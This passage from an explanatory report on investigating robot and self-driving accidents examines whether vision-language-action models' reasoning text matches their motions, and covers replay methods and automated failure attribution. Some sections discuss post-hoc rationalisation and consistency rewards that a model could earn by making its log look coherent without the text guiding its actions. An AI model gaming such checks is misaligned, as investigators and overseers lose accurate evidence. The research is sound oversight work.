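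But the model's preferred move was usually fixed long before it was stated in the text. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move each time. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 cases with an identifiable statement of the decision, the preferred move had stopped changing before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

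These results are compatible. Earlier reasoning can shape a choice that a later sentence only states, while a new sentence that contradicts the choice can still change it. An investigator who finds "so I will go left" in a transcript should look through the preceding text for what led to the choice, rather than treat that sentence as the moment of decision. A recorder that keeps only the final sentence to save space may discard the reasoning that led to the choice.

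A robot's trace of a few short sentences leaves less room for such a delay, and a grid with four possible moves is much simpler than a kitchen or a hospital ward. The agent also had a text map instead of a camera, so no direct path from image to motion competed with the reasoning. This may partly explain why the text had so much more influence here than in DeepThinkVLA. Even so, accurate text did not guarantee a sensible move. In three reported cases, the model correctly stated that a wall blocked the way and then chose to walk into it.

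## Studies that compare the text with the scene and the motion

Researchers can also count how often a robot's motion agrees with its text, without editing the text. This doesn't require access to the model, so an investigator with a good log could do the same for the hours before an accident. Agreement is weaker evidence than the result of editing the text, but the counts show where the text tends to be wrong and how much training can improve agreement.

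### Correct plans and wrong motions

Wu and colleagues found that their simulated robot's plans were more reliable than its motions. In one example, the robot planned to pick up the soup but grasped the cream cheese. After training on ten household tasks, the model wrote correct plans for those tasks every time, yet it failed in about 8% of 500 episodes. Those failures must have come from actions that did not carry out the plan.

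The researchers then added the check mentioned earlier, which simulates ten candidate motions for each step. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, compares each outcome with the text, and the robot executes the first motion whose outcome matches. The check does not correct the plan itself.

| Test | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, smallest training set | 92% | 96% |
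| Familiar tasks, medium training set | 86% | 94% |
| Familiar tasks, largest training set | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera viewpoint | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of tasks, smallest training set | 18% | 16% |
| New combinations of tasks, medium training set | 23% | 26% |
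| New combinations of tasks, largest training set | 38% | 53% |

The four tests with altered wording or scenes used the largest training set. Two of the published averages for familiar tasks are about two points lower than averages calculated from the individual task results, but the check helped by either set of figures. With the largest training set, the robot completed the soup and butter task, one of the new combinations, in 42% of attempts without the check and 60% with it.

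These gains don't measure how often the motion contradicted the text. GPT-4o judged whether each outcome completed the planned step, so a dropped can of soup and a wrong object both failed the check. The check also misses some contradictions, because it can help only if at least one of the ten candidates is good. This may be why the check brought no gain on new combinations with the smallest training set.

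GPT-4o also made mistakes. It sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and it did worse when one object hid another. The simulated robot could test each candidate in an exact copy of its world, an advantage a real robot would lack.

The drop to 25% with a new background and viewpoint matters most for accidents, which presumably happen more often in conditions that the training did not cover. A manufacturer could truthfully report that its robot carries out 92% of its correct plans on familiar tasks, but that figure would be a poor guide to how the robot performs in a ward with new lighting and a repositioned camera.

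This kind of check also gives the text a defined role, because GPT-4o uses the text to choose which motion the robot executes. The text is therefore somewhat like the object labels in Uber's software, although GPT-4o's judgement is much harder to document than a fixed rule.

### A planner's command for a screw

A real robot produced an even clearer mismatch. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested a small tabletop arm with a separate planner and executor. The planner, Google's Gemini 3.0, received a camera image and wrote a short command. The executor then ran for 20 steps before the planner received another image.

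In one trial, the robot had to put a screw on a plate. The planner wrote "grasp the screw", but the executor picked up an ear of corn. The planner sent a command to release the corn and then repeated "grasp the screw", but the executor picked up the corn again. On the third and fourth attempts, it picked up a mushroom, and the screw stayed on the table throughout the trial.

All four commands were right for the task, but none matched what the gripper did next. An investigator who had only the commands might conclude that the robot had picked up the screw. The planner's longer text would correct this, because it usually recorded the error once a new image arrived. For example, the text after the second attempt includes the words "has mistakenly grasped the corn instead of the screw". A recorder that kept only the commands would lose this evidence, though the command "release the corn" would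 still be a strong hint of the error.

Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the executor, which failed to recognise the screw. Its training data did not include the names of the objects in this group of tests. The robot grasped something each time, so the executor evidently followed the word "grasp", which shows that a command can succeed in part.

The planner also contributed to the failure by repeating a command that had already failed. In this version of the system, the researchers allowed it to write only subtasks. When they also let it give directions of movement and the positions of objects in the image, average progress rose from 30% to 80% on the screw task and from 64% to 84% across all tasks. An investigator could reasonably trace the failure to the design decision to limit the planner's commands.

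Positions would also make a log easier to check. An investigator can mark the coordinates from "pick up the object at [x, y]" on the stored image and see which object they fall on, but can't tell from the word "screw" alone which object the executor matched it to.

Commands for simple movements have the opposite problem, because the executor adds a target that the text doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues noticed that an empty gripper told to "move left" would typically move left and down, towards an object it could pick up. If it was holding something, it might move left and up, towards a container. If a care robot followed "move left" by reaching for a bottle of ibuprofen, it would have done what its text described, but it would have chosen the bottle based on the image.

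### Instructions about how to act

The screw command specified what the executor should pick up. Text can also specify how to act, such as which end of an object to grasp. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLA models follow such details. The researchers supplied the instructions, so the results don't directly measure how well a model follows text it wrote itself. The results are more relevant to a robot whose executor receives text from a separate planner.

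The researchers ran five models on a simulated robot arm and collected the episodes that failed. For each failure, another model generated a correction of one or two sentences from the video. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand, and 44 fitted the actual failure. They then reran each failed episode with the correction, with a reversed version of it, or with only a new random seed.

For the three general-purpose models, 12.8% of 390 failed episodes succeeded when rerun with the correction, 11.8% with its reverse, and 28.2% with a new seed and no correction. The new seed had an advantage, because the corrected runs kept the seed that had already led to failure. The correction and its reverse were both tested with that original seed, so the small difference between them suggests that the content of the correction hardly mattered. Two models designed to follow instructions better had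 lower success rates throughout, with 6.8% for the correction and 3.4% for its reverse.

Success is an indirect measure of whether a robot follows a correction, since it can follow one and still fail. Park and colleagues therefore compared the gripper's paths under opposite instructions, such as moving left and moving right. They counted an episode as following the instruction if the gripper went further in the stated direction than under the opposite instruction. Only about 53% of episodes passed, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

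They suspected that the training data was the cause. A typical recording of a robot has one instruction for the whole episode, such as "put the carrot on the plate", which stays the same while the arm approaches, grasps and carries the object. A model trained on such recordings can learn which task to do without learning how the wording should change each movement. The group added a sentence about the robot's movement to each part of 43,771 recorded episodes and retrained the models. The gripper then followed the stated direction in about 84% of episodes, but task success did not improve consistently.

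The improvement did not extend to instructions unlike those in the new training data. In one test, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the robot could learn which side was open only from the instruction. The retrained models reached the goal in about 25 of 120 episodes, and in each of those episodes the gripper passed over the barrier. In another test, the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp. The retrained models grasped the correct end in 35.3% of successful episodes, below the 50% expected by chance.

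The researchers also measured the models' attention to the corrections, meaning how heavily the network weighted those words when it produced actions. The ratio of attention on the correction to attention on the original instruction ranged from 0.41 to 1.03. Even the models with the highest ratios did not perform clearly better with a correction than with its reverse. An investigator therefore could not infer from heavy attention to a sentence that the robot had followed it.

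All these tests used one type of simulated arm on short tasks, but their results match those from editing DeepThinkVLA's text, where object names mattered more than directions. If a planner's log contains "pick up the paracetamol from the left, by the cap", the name of the drug is probably a better guide to the motion than the side or the cap. The side and the cap could deserve more weight if the model was trained on detailed descriptions of movement.

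### Five links in a driving model's text

Foutter and colleagues divided the agreement between text and motion into five links, so that it is possible to see where a trace goes wrong. They started with the comparison of two Alpamayo versions mentioned earlier. The later version had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training favours those that score best. For each of the 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the text had changed and whether it fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version planned the more accurate path.

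Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the new text was better, but it also improved in some cases where neither text fitted the scene. Training can also teach a model to carry out the same sentence more precisely, for example by stopping more smoothly after writing "Slow down for the cyclist". These cases therefore don't show that the car ignored its text.

For the larger study, the group trained its own driving model on scenes from the United States to write a scene description, a justification and a decision, such as "yield" combined with "lane keeping". The model then planned a path for the next six seconds, but no car drove these paths. The group used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the links on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany.

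| Link | Before reinforcement learning | After training on path accuracy alone | After training for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image to scene description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Scene description to justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification to decision | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Decision to path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification to path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
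| All five links | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

From the start, the model's justifications agreed well with its decisions, because both are text and the model had learned to write them together. The text agreed less well with the scene and the motion. Before reinforcement learning, about half the scene descriptions contained an important claim that the image did not support, and fewer than half the paths followed the justification. The coherence of a reasoning trace is therefore poor evidence that the trace describes the scene or the motion correctly.

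The failures also tended to occur together. After training for consistency, 30.8% of cases failed the link from image to description and 28.9% failed the link from justification to path. Only 38.6% failed any link, so at least 21.1% failed both of these. When the scene description was wrong, the path therefore failed to follow the justification at least two-thirds of the time. An investigator who finds a false description in a trace should be more suspicious of the rest of it. But part of the overlap could come from the judging, because Gemini assessed all the links in a single answer and one apparent error may have influenced its other verdicts.

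The results for the second link don't directly test whether the model's justification followed from its description of the scene. In the paper's theory, the link runs from the description to the justification, but Gemini's instructions were to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description.

### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues also prove a result about what these links can establish. Let o be the image, z₁ the scene description, z₂ the justification, z₃ the decision and a the path. For any earlier item u and later item v, let R(u, v) be 1 if v is consistent with u and 0 if it is not. The score for a whole trace is

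F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

so a single broken link makes F equal to 0.

The proof assumes a perfect judge and a model that is faithful in a strict sense, in which each stage depends only on the stage before it:

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃)

Everything relevant in the description must then come from the image, everything in the justification from the description, everything in the decision from the justification, and everything in the path from the decision. The judge would accept these four links. It would also accept the fifth, between the justification and the path, because the path's content can still be traced to the justification, even though the justification can affect the path only through the decision. All five values are 1, so F is 1 for every trace the model can produce.

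A value of F = 1 does not show that the text is faithful, because text can fit both the image and the path even if the model worked out the path without it. The researchers call such text a post-hoc rationalisation. An unbroken chain in a log could therefore come from faithful text or from a rationalisation, while a broken link is evidence against faithfulness.

The argument from a broken link assumes that a stage which depends on the text before it will also follow the text's meaning. The driving model ORION is a counterexample, since it drove faster when researchers inserted text about stopping for a pedestrian. The command "grasp the screw" may likewise have triggered the grasp of the corn. In such cases, the text helps cause a motion that contradicts it. An investigator who finds a mismatch can conclude that the robot did not carry out its text as written, but can't dismiss the text as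 irrelevant to the accident.

### How well the judge agreed with people

The 20,000 scenes were too many to check by hand, so the percentages depend on Gemini's labels. To test those labels, four people independently labelled all five links in 100 traces. The comparison between Gemini's labels and the majority's left out ties, which are probably the hardest cases.

| Link | Gemini agreed with the majority | Kappa |
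|---|---|---|
| Camera image to scene description | 78 of 90 | 0.68 |
| Scene description to justification | 79 of 91 | 0.52 |
| Justification to decision | 90 of 95 | 0.83 |
| Decision to path | 83 of 94 | 0.73 |
| Justification to path | 83 of 94 | 0.74 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It matters here because the links usually hold, so a judge that accepted almost everything would often agree with people.

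The annotators also disagreed with each other. Their average pairwise kappa was only 0.48 for the link from image to description, mainly because one of the four used a different standard. On most links, Gemini agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. It did worse on the second link, where its average kappa with them was 0.39, compared with 0.53 between annotators.

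This seems good enough to show that the links to the path were much weaker than the link from justification to decision. It is less reliable for small differences between models, because Gemini may have consistent biases that a larger sample would not remove. Its instructions were also to accept a justification too vague to make any specific claim about movement. "Proceed with care" would pass with almost any path, but it would be of little use to an investigator.

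### Training the text to agree with the motion

The rise from 27.7% to 61.4% came from rewarding consistency. The group trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on 40,000 traces with labels from Gemini to estimate the probability that each link holds. The researchers had inserted errors into many of the traces. On 250 test labels, Pinocchio had a balanced accuracy of 87%, a measure that gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases.

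During reinforcement learning, the driving model produced 16 answers for each scene. Each answer's reward depended on how close its path was to the human driver's, whether its format was correct, and the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. The logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number, so one bad link could cancel the benefit of four good ones.

Much of the improvement didn't depend on Pinocchio. Training on path accuracy alone raised the share with all five links intact to 43.4%, nearly half of the total gain. Another version, rewarded by a general-purpose model that compared its answers with reference answers, reached 57.5%. The version trained with Pinocchio scored 3.9 points higher than that because it did better on the links to the path. It did worse on the description and the justification, the two links that Pinocchio judged least accurately.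 Gemini had also supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio, so the final test partly measured how well the driving model had learned to produce answers that Gemini would rate highly.

A more basic objection is that this kind of training may make the log look better without making the text faithful. A model can earn the reward by changing its path to follow its text, by writing text that better describes the path it would have planned anyway, or by making fewer specific claims. The reward is the same in each case, and the proof shows why counting intact links cannot distinguish them.

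One comparison model received a higher reward when its path was more probable with its own text than with text for a different manoeuvre, which comes closer to rewarding dependence on the text. All five links held in 43.9% of its cases, almost the same as with training on path accuracy alone, so the reward did little for consistency, whether or not it made the path depend more on the text.

The researchers' best reply to the objection is that the model trained with Pinocchio also responded better to hazards. They used Gemini to add a hazard to the image of each of 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire in the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's answers for the original and altered scenes, and scored the text, the path and the agreement between them from 0 to 2, where only a 2 counted as a success.

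The consistency-trained model succeeded on overall agreement in 7.6% of scenes, while three other models, including Alpamayo 1.5, succeeded in 4.5% or 4.6%. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is only five scenes versus three, which could easily be chance. The result for the path alone is somewhat stronger. The consistency-trained model succeeded in 21 scenes, the model trained only on path accuracy in 16, and Alpamayo in ten.

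Better reactions would be valuable for safety, but they aren't evidence that the text produced them. The consistency-trained model's path changed appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text both identified the hazard and gave a suitable response in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the path changed appropriately without fully adequate text. Some of those changes may have been chance variation between two runs. The others suggest that information about the hazard reached the path directly from the image, even after training for consistency.

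To answer the objection, the researchers would have to change the text and keep the image fixed. Such edits have had mixed results on Alpamayo 1.5 and DeepThinkVLA, which suggests that training for agreement may make some models depend more on the text, but not reliably.

Training a robot for consistency between its text and motion makes the text harder for investigators to assess, even if it makes the robot safer. Without this training, frequent mismatches are a sign that the text may not guide the motion. If training removes the mismatches but leaves the direct path from camera to motion in place, investigators lose that sign even though the text still may not guide the motion. A manufacturer that rewards agreement between text and motion should therefore disclose this and publish the results of edits to the text alongside its consistency scores.

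## Working back from the record to the fault

An investigator can start by checking, for each log entry, whether the text fit the scene and whether the motion matched the text. Images and sensor readings from the same moment are usually enough to check both, even without access to the model. The results narrow the list of possible faults and indicate what data to look for next.

| Did the text fit the scene? | Did the motion match the text? | Candidate faults | Data that would separate them |
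|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wrong or unclear instruction; unsafe step chosen by the planner; weak grip from the executor or hardware; slippery object or moving person in the surroundings | The user's command and the full prompt; force readings; later images; maintenance records |
| Yes | No | Executor error; a guard that clipped the commands; motor or brake failure; an obstacle in the surroundings | The model's actions, the clipped commands and the positions reached; motor current; repeated runs |
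| No | Yes | Perception error; an outdated statement repeated by the planner; a faulty camera or sensor; a change in the surroundings after the image | The exact image and its time; the full prompt; a second sensor; replay with corrected text |
| No | No | Separate faults in perception and the executor; motion that followed the camera instead of the text; text logged at the wrong time | Both clock readings; the number linking each text to its action chunk; replay with original, corrected and no text |

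The investigator should answer the questions for each statement in a trace, since one sentence can be true and the next false. A motion that attempts what the text says counts as a match even if it fails. "Pick up the ibuprofen" fits the scene if the ibuprofen is there, even if the nurse asked for paracetamol, so a wrong goal may come from the instruction or the planner. When the text is false, the correct motion may depart from it, as when a robot writes that it is holding a cup while its arm reaches down to retrieve the cup from the floor.

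People seem able to sort robot failures into broad categories consistently. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers independently classified 30 failed robot episodes as planning, navigation or manipulation failures. All three agreed on 13 of the 15 manipulation failures. The simulator gave them the true state of every object, an advantage a real investigator would not have.

### A household accident

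Suppose that a household robot with two arms makes tea. Its left gripper holds a cup by the handle while its right arm pours from a pot. A single model writes the text and moves both arms. One afternoon, hot tea runs off the table and scalds a guest's leg. The log, with invented values, contains these entries:

| Time | Text in force | Left finger width | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10:02.0 | Pick up the cup with the left hand. | 60 mm, closing to 9 mm | Left gripper closes on the handle |
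| 16:10:04.5 | The left hand is holding the cup. Move it under the spout. | 9 mm | Left arm moves towards the pot |
| 16:10:06.1 | Unchanged | Drops from 9 mm to 0 mm | Left arm keeps moving |
| 16:10:07.0 | The left hand is holding the cup. Pour the tea. | 0 mm | Right wrist tilts the pot |

A finger width of 0 mm means the fingers are touching and the gripper is empty, unless the sensor is broken. The force on the left wrist fell by the weight of the cup at 16:10:06.1, and the next image shows the cup lying on the table, so the sensor reading was correct and the last text was false. DeepThinkVLA made the same kind of error in nearly a third of its statements about its grip.

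The right arm did pour, so the motion in the last entry matched the text, even though the text was false. The image behind that text was taken at 16:10:06.8, after the cup fell, so the scene hadn't changed between the image and the text. The cup is clearly visible, which makes a faulty camera unlikely. Either the model misread the image or it repeated its earlier statement without checking. The full prompt supports the second explanation, because its list of completed steps included "cup picked up".

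The possible faults are different for the entry from 16:10:04.5. Its text was true when the model wrote it, and the left arm did as described until the cup slipped. The grip may have been too weak, the cup too heavy or the handle wet. Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated these three causes in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*. A classifier trained on wrist force and gripper data identified the right cause in 98.6% of cases, and the best image classifier did so in 54.5%. The simulator's images didn't show weight, friction or grip force, so the gap partly reflects the design of the test. The result still supports recording force at short intervals, because neither the text nor the camera is likely to explain a slip.

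The scald therefore had at least two causes. The tea would have gone into the cup if the cup had stayed in the gripper, and the robot might not have poured if it had detected the loss. Whether the false text contributed to the scald depends on whether the robot would have acted differently if the text had been correct.

### Twenty replays with each text

Investigators who have the model can replay the moment before the pour. They give it the inputs recorded for 16:10:07.0, make its trace begin with the original sentence, "The left hand is holding the cup", and let it write the next step and produce an action chunk. They do this 20 times. They then do it another 20 times with the sentence "The left hand is empty", and count how often the first chunk tilts the pot. These invented counts illustrate four possible results:

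| Pours with original text | Pours with corrected text | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | The false statement probably contributed to the pour |
| 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The robot pours whichever statement it has, so the cause is probably elsewhere |
| 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The pour was a rare outcome, or the replay lacks one of the original inputs |
| 8 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The text affects the motion, but not in the way its meaning suggests |

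A difference as large as 18 pours against 3 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. But the robot also poured three times with true text, so something else, perhaps the user's request for tea, can also lead to a pour. To investigate why the text was false, the team can let the model write its own first sentence from the same image, with and without the list of completed steps, and count how often it repeats the false statement.

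Twenty runs are too few to exclude a moderate effect. With counts of 18 and 17, the true difference could still be about 20 percentage points. If the model makes a particular mistake in one run in ten, there is a 12% chance that it won't appear in 20 replays. The investigators should also run 20 replays with a paraphrase as a baseline, as in the experiments on driving models.

The runs with the original text are essential because some failures disappear when the software runs again unchanged. Canale and Soulis (2026) used a similar control in *ReplayRCA*, which tests how well language models diagnose failures by software agents. They restored the situation before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the agent continue five times. They then subtracted the success rate of five "placebo" runs, which repeated the agent's original action, from the success rate with the replacement. They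 discarded 40 of their 143 candidate runs because the outcome was too unstable when the agent restarted.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related method that reruns one step many times and measures how the outcomes shift. Its validation used only synthetic cases with known answers, so its reliability on real failures is unknown.

### What a replay needs

A replay needs the same model weights, the exact inputs and the same software settings. To repeat a particular run exactly, it also needs the same random numbers. The seed alone may not be enough, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) showed with a test environment for software agents.

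In this environment, the agents' tools fail at random. Replays started from 24 saved states, restored in processes that used the original seeds, and followed a fixed set of actions without any language model. The restored states had the same digital fingerprints as the originals. Yet the replays diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20%.

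A seed determines a long sequence of random numbers, and the replays had started at the wrong place in it. When the researchers also restored the place in the sequence, all 24 states matched the live run. The faulty replays had always agreed with one another, and the final task results were identical throughout, so comparing the replays with each other or checking the results would not have revealed the problem. Investigators should therefore compare their replays with the recorded action chunk.

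The tea robot might have drawn thousands of random numbers between being switched on and the accident. Its recorder would have to store the place in that sequence, or the robot's software could set and log a new seed for every chunk. Investigators could then repeat the accident's exact draw with corrected text. The 20-and-20 comparison requires less, because its replays only have to produce each outcome as often as the live robot would.

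### Why replay can't recreate the accident

The recorded images in a replay don't respond to the motor commands the model produces. If the corrected text makes the left arm reach for the fallen cup, the next camera image should show the arm lower, but the recording shows it where it actually was. From then on, the model would be reacting to images that don't show the effects of its new actions. The replay is therefore sound for one action chunk, about half a second in the earlier examples, and becomes less reliable with every chunk after that.

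Canale and Soulis could let their agents continue because their environment was a simulated shop office in which the same actions always gave the same results. Before each test, they checked that they could reproduce every recorded result exactly. In a kitchen, the same actions can give different results. To follow the robot further, investigators would need a simulator or a similar robot with a similar cup, and they would have to estimate the wetness of the handle and the guest's position. A small error in friction could change whether the cup slips.

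Repeated trials can still help distinguish a fault in one component from a fault in another. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a method that holds the grasp fixed and repeats the task. If most attempts with a sound grasp succeed, a failure with that grasp more likely came from planning or control. For the tea robot, investigators could place the cup firmly in the gripper and have the robot repeatedly move it under the spout.

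If the planner and executor are separate, investigators can also replace one and keep the other. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* to find out which parts of such robots affect performance. In one simulated comparison, success fell from 73.3% to 32.0% when they retrained the executor on a single instruction. An executor update could therefore cause failures even if the planner's commands were as good as before. Such a test shows how often a component causes failures, which helps investigators judge how likely it is to have caused a particular accident.

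### When two faults hide each other

The usual test for a cause is to ask whether the accident would have happened without it. This works for the tea accident, since correcting either fault would probably have prevented the scald. The test can fail when each of two faults would have caused the accident on its own.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, studied a simulated robot that had to turn a key with one arm while pushing a door with the other. It failed in 584 of 758 attempts. In 119 of the failures, the hands acted at different times and the push was too weak. When the researchers corrected only the timing, the door opened in three of these 119 cases. When they lowered only the force the lock required, the door never opened. When they did both, it opened every time.

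Why-because analysis relies on the same test. Testing one fault at a time would have ruled out both faults as causes in 116 of the 119 attempts. Investigators should therefore test corrections together as well as separately. When they work from logs and replays, they tend to favour single explanations, because they naturally change one sentence and check whether the accident still happens.

Bonin and colleagues also measured how well different diagnoses guided repair in 386 failures where both arms had made the right movements but the timing, the force or both were wrong. Naming a single cause led to a successful repair within two attempts in 211 cases. Another method checked only whether the hands had acted together, made the matching correction, and corrected both timing and force if that failed. It repaired 297 cases, as many as when the true cause was known, but needed a second attempt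 more often.

### The error rate of an automated judge

After the tea accident, the manufacturer might want to know how often its other robots' motions contradict their text. Nobody could read millions of entries, so the manufacturer might have a model judge them. Suppose 10% of the entries are true mismatches, and the judge is right 88% of the time on both matches and mismatches. The 88% is close to how often Gemini agreed with human annotators on whether a driving model's path followed its decision.

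Out of 1,000 entries, 100 are true mismatches, and the judge flags 88 of them. It also wrongly flags 12% of the 900 matches, which adds 108. The share of correct flags is

88 / (88 + 108) ≈ 45%

More than half the flags are therefore wrong, even though the judge is right about most entries. If only 1% of entries were mismatches, about 7% of the flags would be correct. With the same judge, 88% of the flags in the few seconds before an accident would be correct if half the entries there were mismatches.

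A second judge would help if its errors were unrelated to the first judge's. An entry that both flagged would then be a true mismatch about 86% of the time. But two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. The 86% figure also assumes that each judge is as accurate on matches as on mismatches, which an overall agreement rate doesn't establish.

The judge is still useful for making a shortlist. A person could read 196 flagged entries instead of 1,000 and find 88 of the 100 mismatches. But a report that used the raw flags as a count would list nearly twice as many mismatches as there are, and a report on one accident that relied on a single flag would be weaker than the 88% suggests, because fewer than half of the flags are correct.

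### Tests of automated failure attribution

Finding the cause of a failure is harder than comparing one sentence with one motion. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several software agents work together. Three experts took about 84 hours in total to mark the agent and the step that caused each failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

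The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases. The best method for identifying the faulty step was right in 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random choice, averaged over the two kinds of system in the test. The main model was GPT-4o, which is now old. Accuracy on the step fell almost to zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. A later test set, *LongRCA Bench* (2026), has 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. A robot that writes two texts a second would produce 156 texts in 78 seconds.

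Newer models do much better, though on a different measure. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full logs of 62 failures and let each propose one replacement action. Grok 4.7 scored best, with corrections that raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. No difference between individual models was statistically reliable, and for five of the failures, no model's correction worked. The score rewards any correction that works, even one made well after the original fault. For the tea robot, "stop before pouring" would score well without explaining why the cup slipped.

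High scores on older tests can also be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing test sets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only how much a method improves on a guess based on the step's position. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to make its correction at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. A human investigator can be just as tempted to blame the last text before an injury.

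The closest test to a robot investigation comes from *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The system uses fixed rules to turn gripper and arm readings into sentences, such as a statement that the gripper opened, and gives these to Gemini 3.1 Pro with selected camera images. In one example, a gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill wasn't visible until 16.4 seconds.

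| Evidence given to the system | Onset found within half a second | Correct type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Images and sensor readings, short episodes | 71.2% | 72.9% |
| Images only, short episodes | 30.8% | 57.4% |
| Sensor readings only, short episodes | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| Images and sensor readings, long episodes | 40.4% | 57.9% |

The short episodes lasted 12 seconds on average and the long ones 54 seconds. The long set included only 57 failures, so its percentages are rough. The results suggest that readings are most useful for finding when a failure began, while images are needed to identify its type. Dong and colleagues didn't give the system any text written by the robots, so the test didn't measure whether such text would have helped. Rule-based sentences like theirs could be an inexpensive addition to a recorder. A sentence such as "Left gripper closed fully at 16:10:06.1" is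 as easy to read as the robot's own text, and it is accurate as long as the sensor reading is correct.

An automated diagnosis can also depend on how the investigator asks for it. Pathak and Krishna gave six open models images of failed attempts and a list of possible causes. For six combinations of model and failure type, they moved the option "cannot be determined" from last place to first, and in three of them refusals fell from 78–100% to 0–6%. Diagnoses from images alone were never better than always choosing the most common cause. When the force data was added as ten lines of text, four of the six models beat that baseline.

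Bonin and colleagues found a similar problem with Qwen3-VL 8B. The model's internal values indicated almost perfectly which hand had been late, but its answers ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance depending on the wording of the question. An investigator who uses such a model should word each question in several ways and report all the answers.

A persuasive but incomplete log can mislead people as well, as the investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident feared, though that exercise didn't measure how often this happens. As a precaution, one investigator can write an account from the images and sensor readings before seeing the robot's text. If the text changes the account, the team can then check whether it added new evidence or only a more persuasive explanation.

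### What investigators can reach

Much of this depends on who is investigating. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a process model for investigating AI systems after an incident. It covers the collection, preservation, analysis and reporting of evidence at three levels of access. Applied to the tea accident, the levels might look like this:

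| Access | Evidence within reach | Possible investigator | What the investigator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box | Weights, training data and logs | The model's developer | Run the replays and search the training data for the source of the error |
| Grey box | Logs, prompts and settings, but no weights | A care company that runs the robot | Work through the four-way table, but replay only with the developer's help |
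| Black box | Inputs, outputs and visible behaviour | The guest's lawyer | Test a similar robot, which may have a newer model |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the effect with an invented case of a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider concludes with high confidence that corrupted training examples caused the behaviour. The firm using the assistant reaches a conclusion with medium confidence, and the regulator with low confidence, partly because the provider has since updated the model.

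Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The network's internal values may last for only one request, and the full prompt is usually lost unless the software logs it. Weights and training data last much longer, but outsiders can seldom get them. In the tea accident, the list of completed steps that points to the planner would have been lost within a second if the recorder hadn't stored the prompt. To make later tests meaningful, they call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it.

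They present the process as a starting framework and say that nobody has yet evaluated it across real investigations. It also fits robots imperfectly. Most of the causes they list are attacks or tampering, such as corrupted training data, with ordinary harmful errors as the alternative, so the list is little help in deciding whether the planner or the executor was at fault. But a robot accident leaves physical evidence that even the guest's lawyer could examine, here the cup, the gripper and the burn, so black-box findings about a robot may be stronger than those about a chatbot.

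### From the faulty part to the responsible party

Suppose the investigators establish that the model repeated "holding the cup" from its list of completed steps. They have found the component that failed, but several people or organisations could have prevented the harm:

- The developer trained a model that relied on the list when the image contradicted it.
- The integrator, which built the robot from bought-in parts, didn't connect the finger sensor to the model and set no rule against pouring with an empty left gripper.
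- The operator, a care company, had left an update uninstalled for three weeks.
- The user asked for tea while a guest was sitting beside the pot, despite a warning in the manual.

A replay could show that a connected sensor or the newer model would have prevented the pour, but not whose duty it was to make that change. That depends on what each party knew, what it had agreed to do and which precautions were reasonable. The robot's log would be identical whether the developer had told the integrator that the model's statements about its grip were unreliable or had hidden this. Much of the responsibility would move to the integrator in the first case and back to the developer in the second.

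The vocabulary of attribution research can obscure the difference between causing a failure and being liable for it. Zhang and colleagues define the "failure-responsible agent" as a piece of software whose corrected action would have turned failure into success. When several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. In the tea accident, that rule would select the slipping cup and leave out the false statement. The rule is a reasonable way to label a dataset, but the order of two faults is little help in deciding which company should pay for the guest's treatment.

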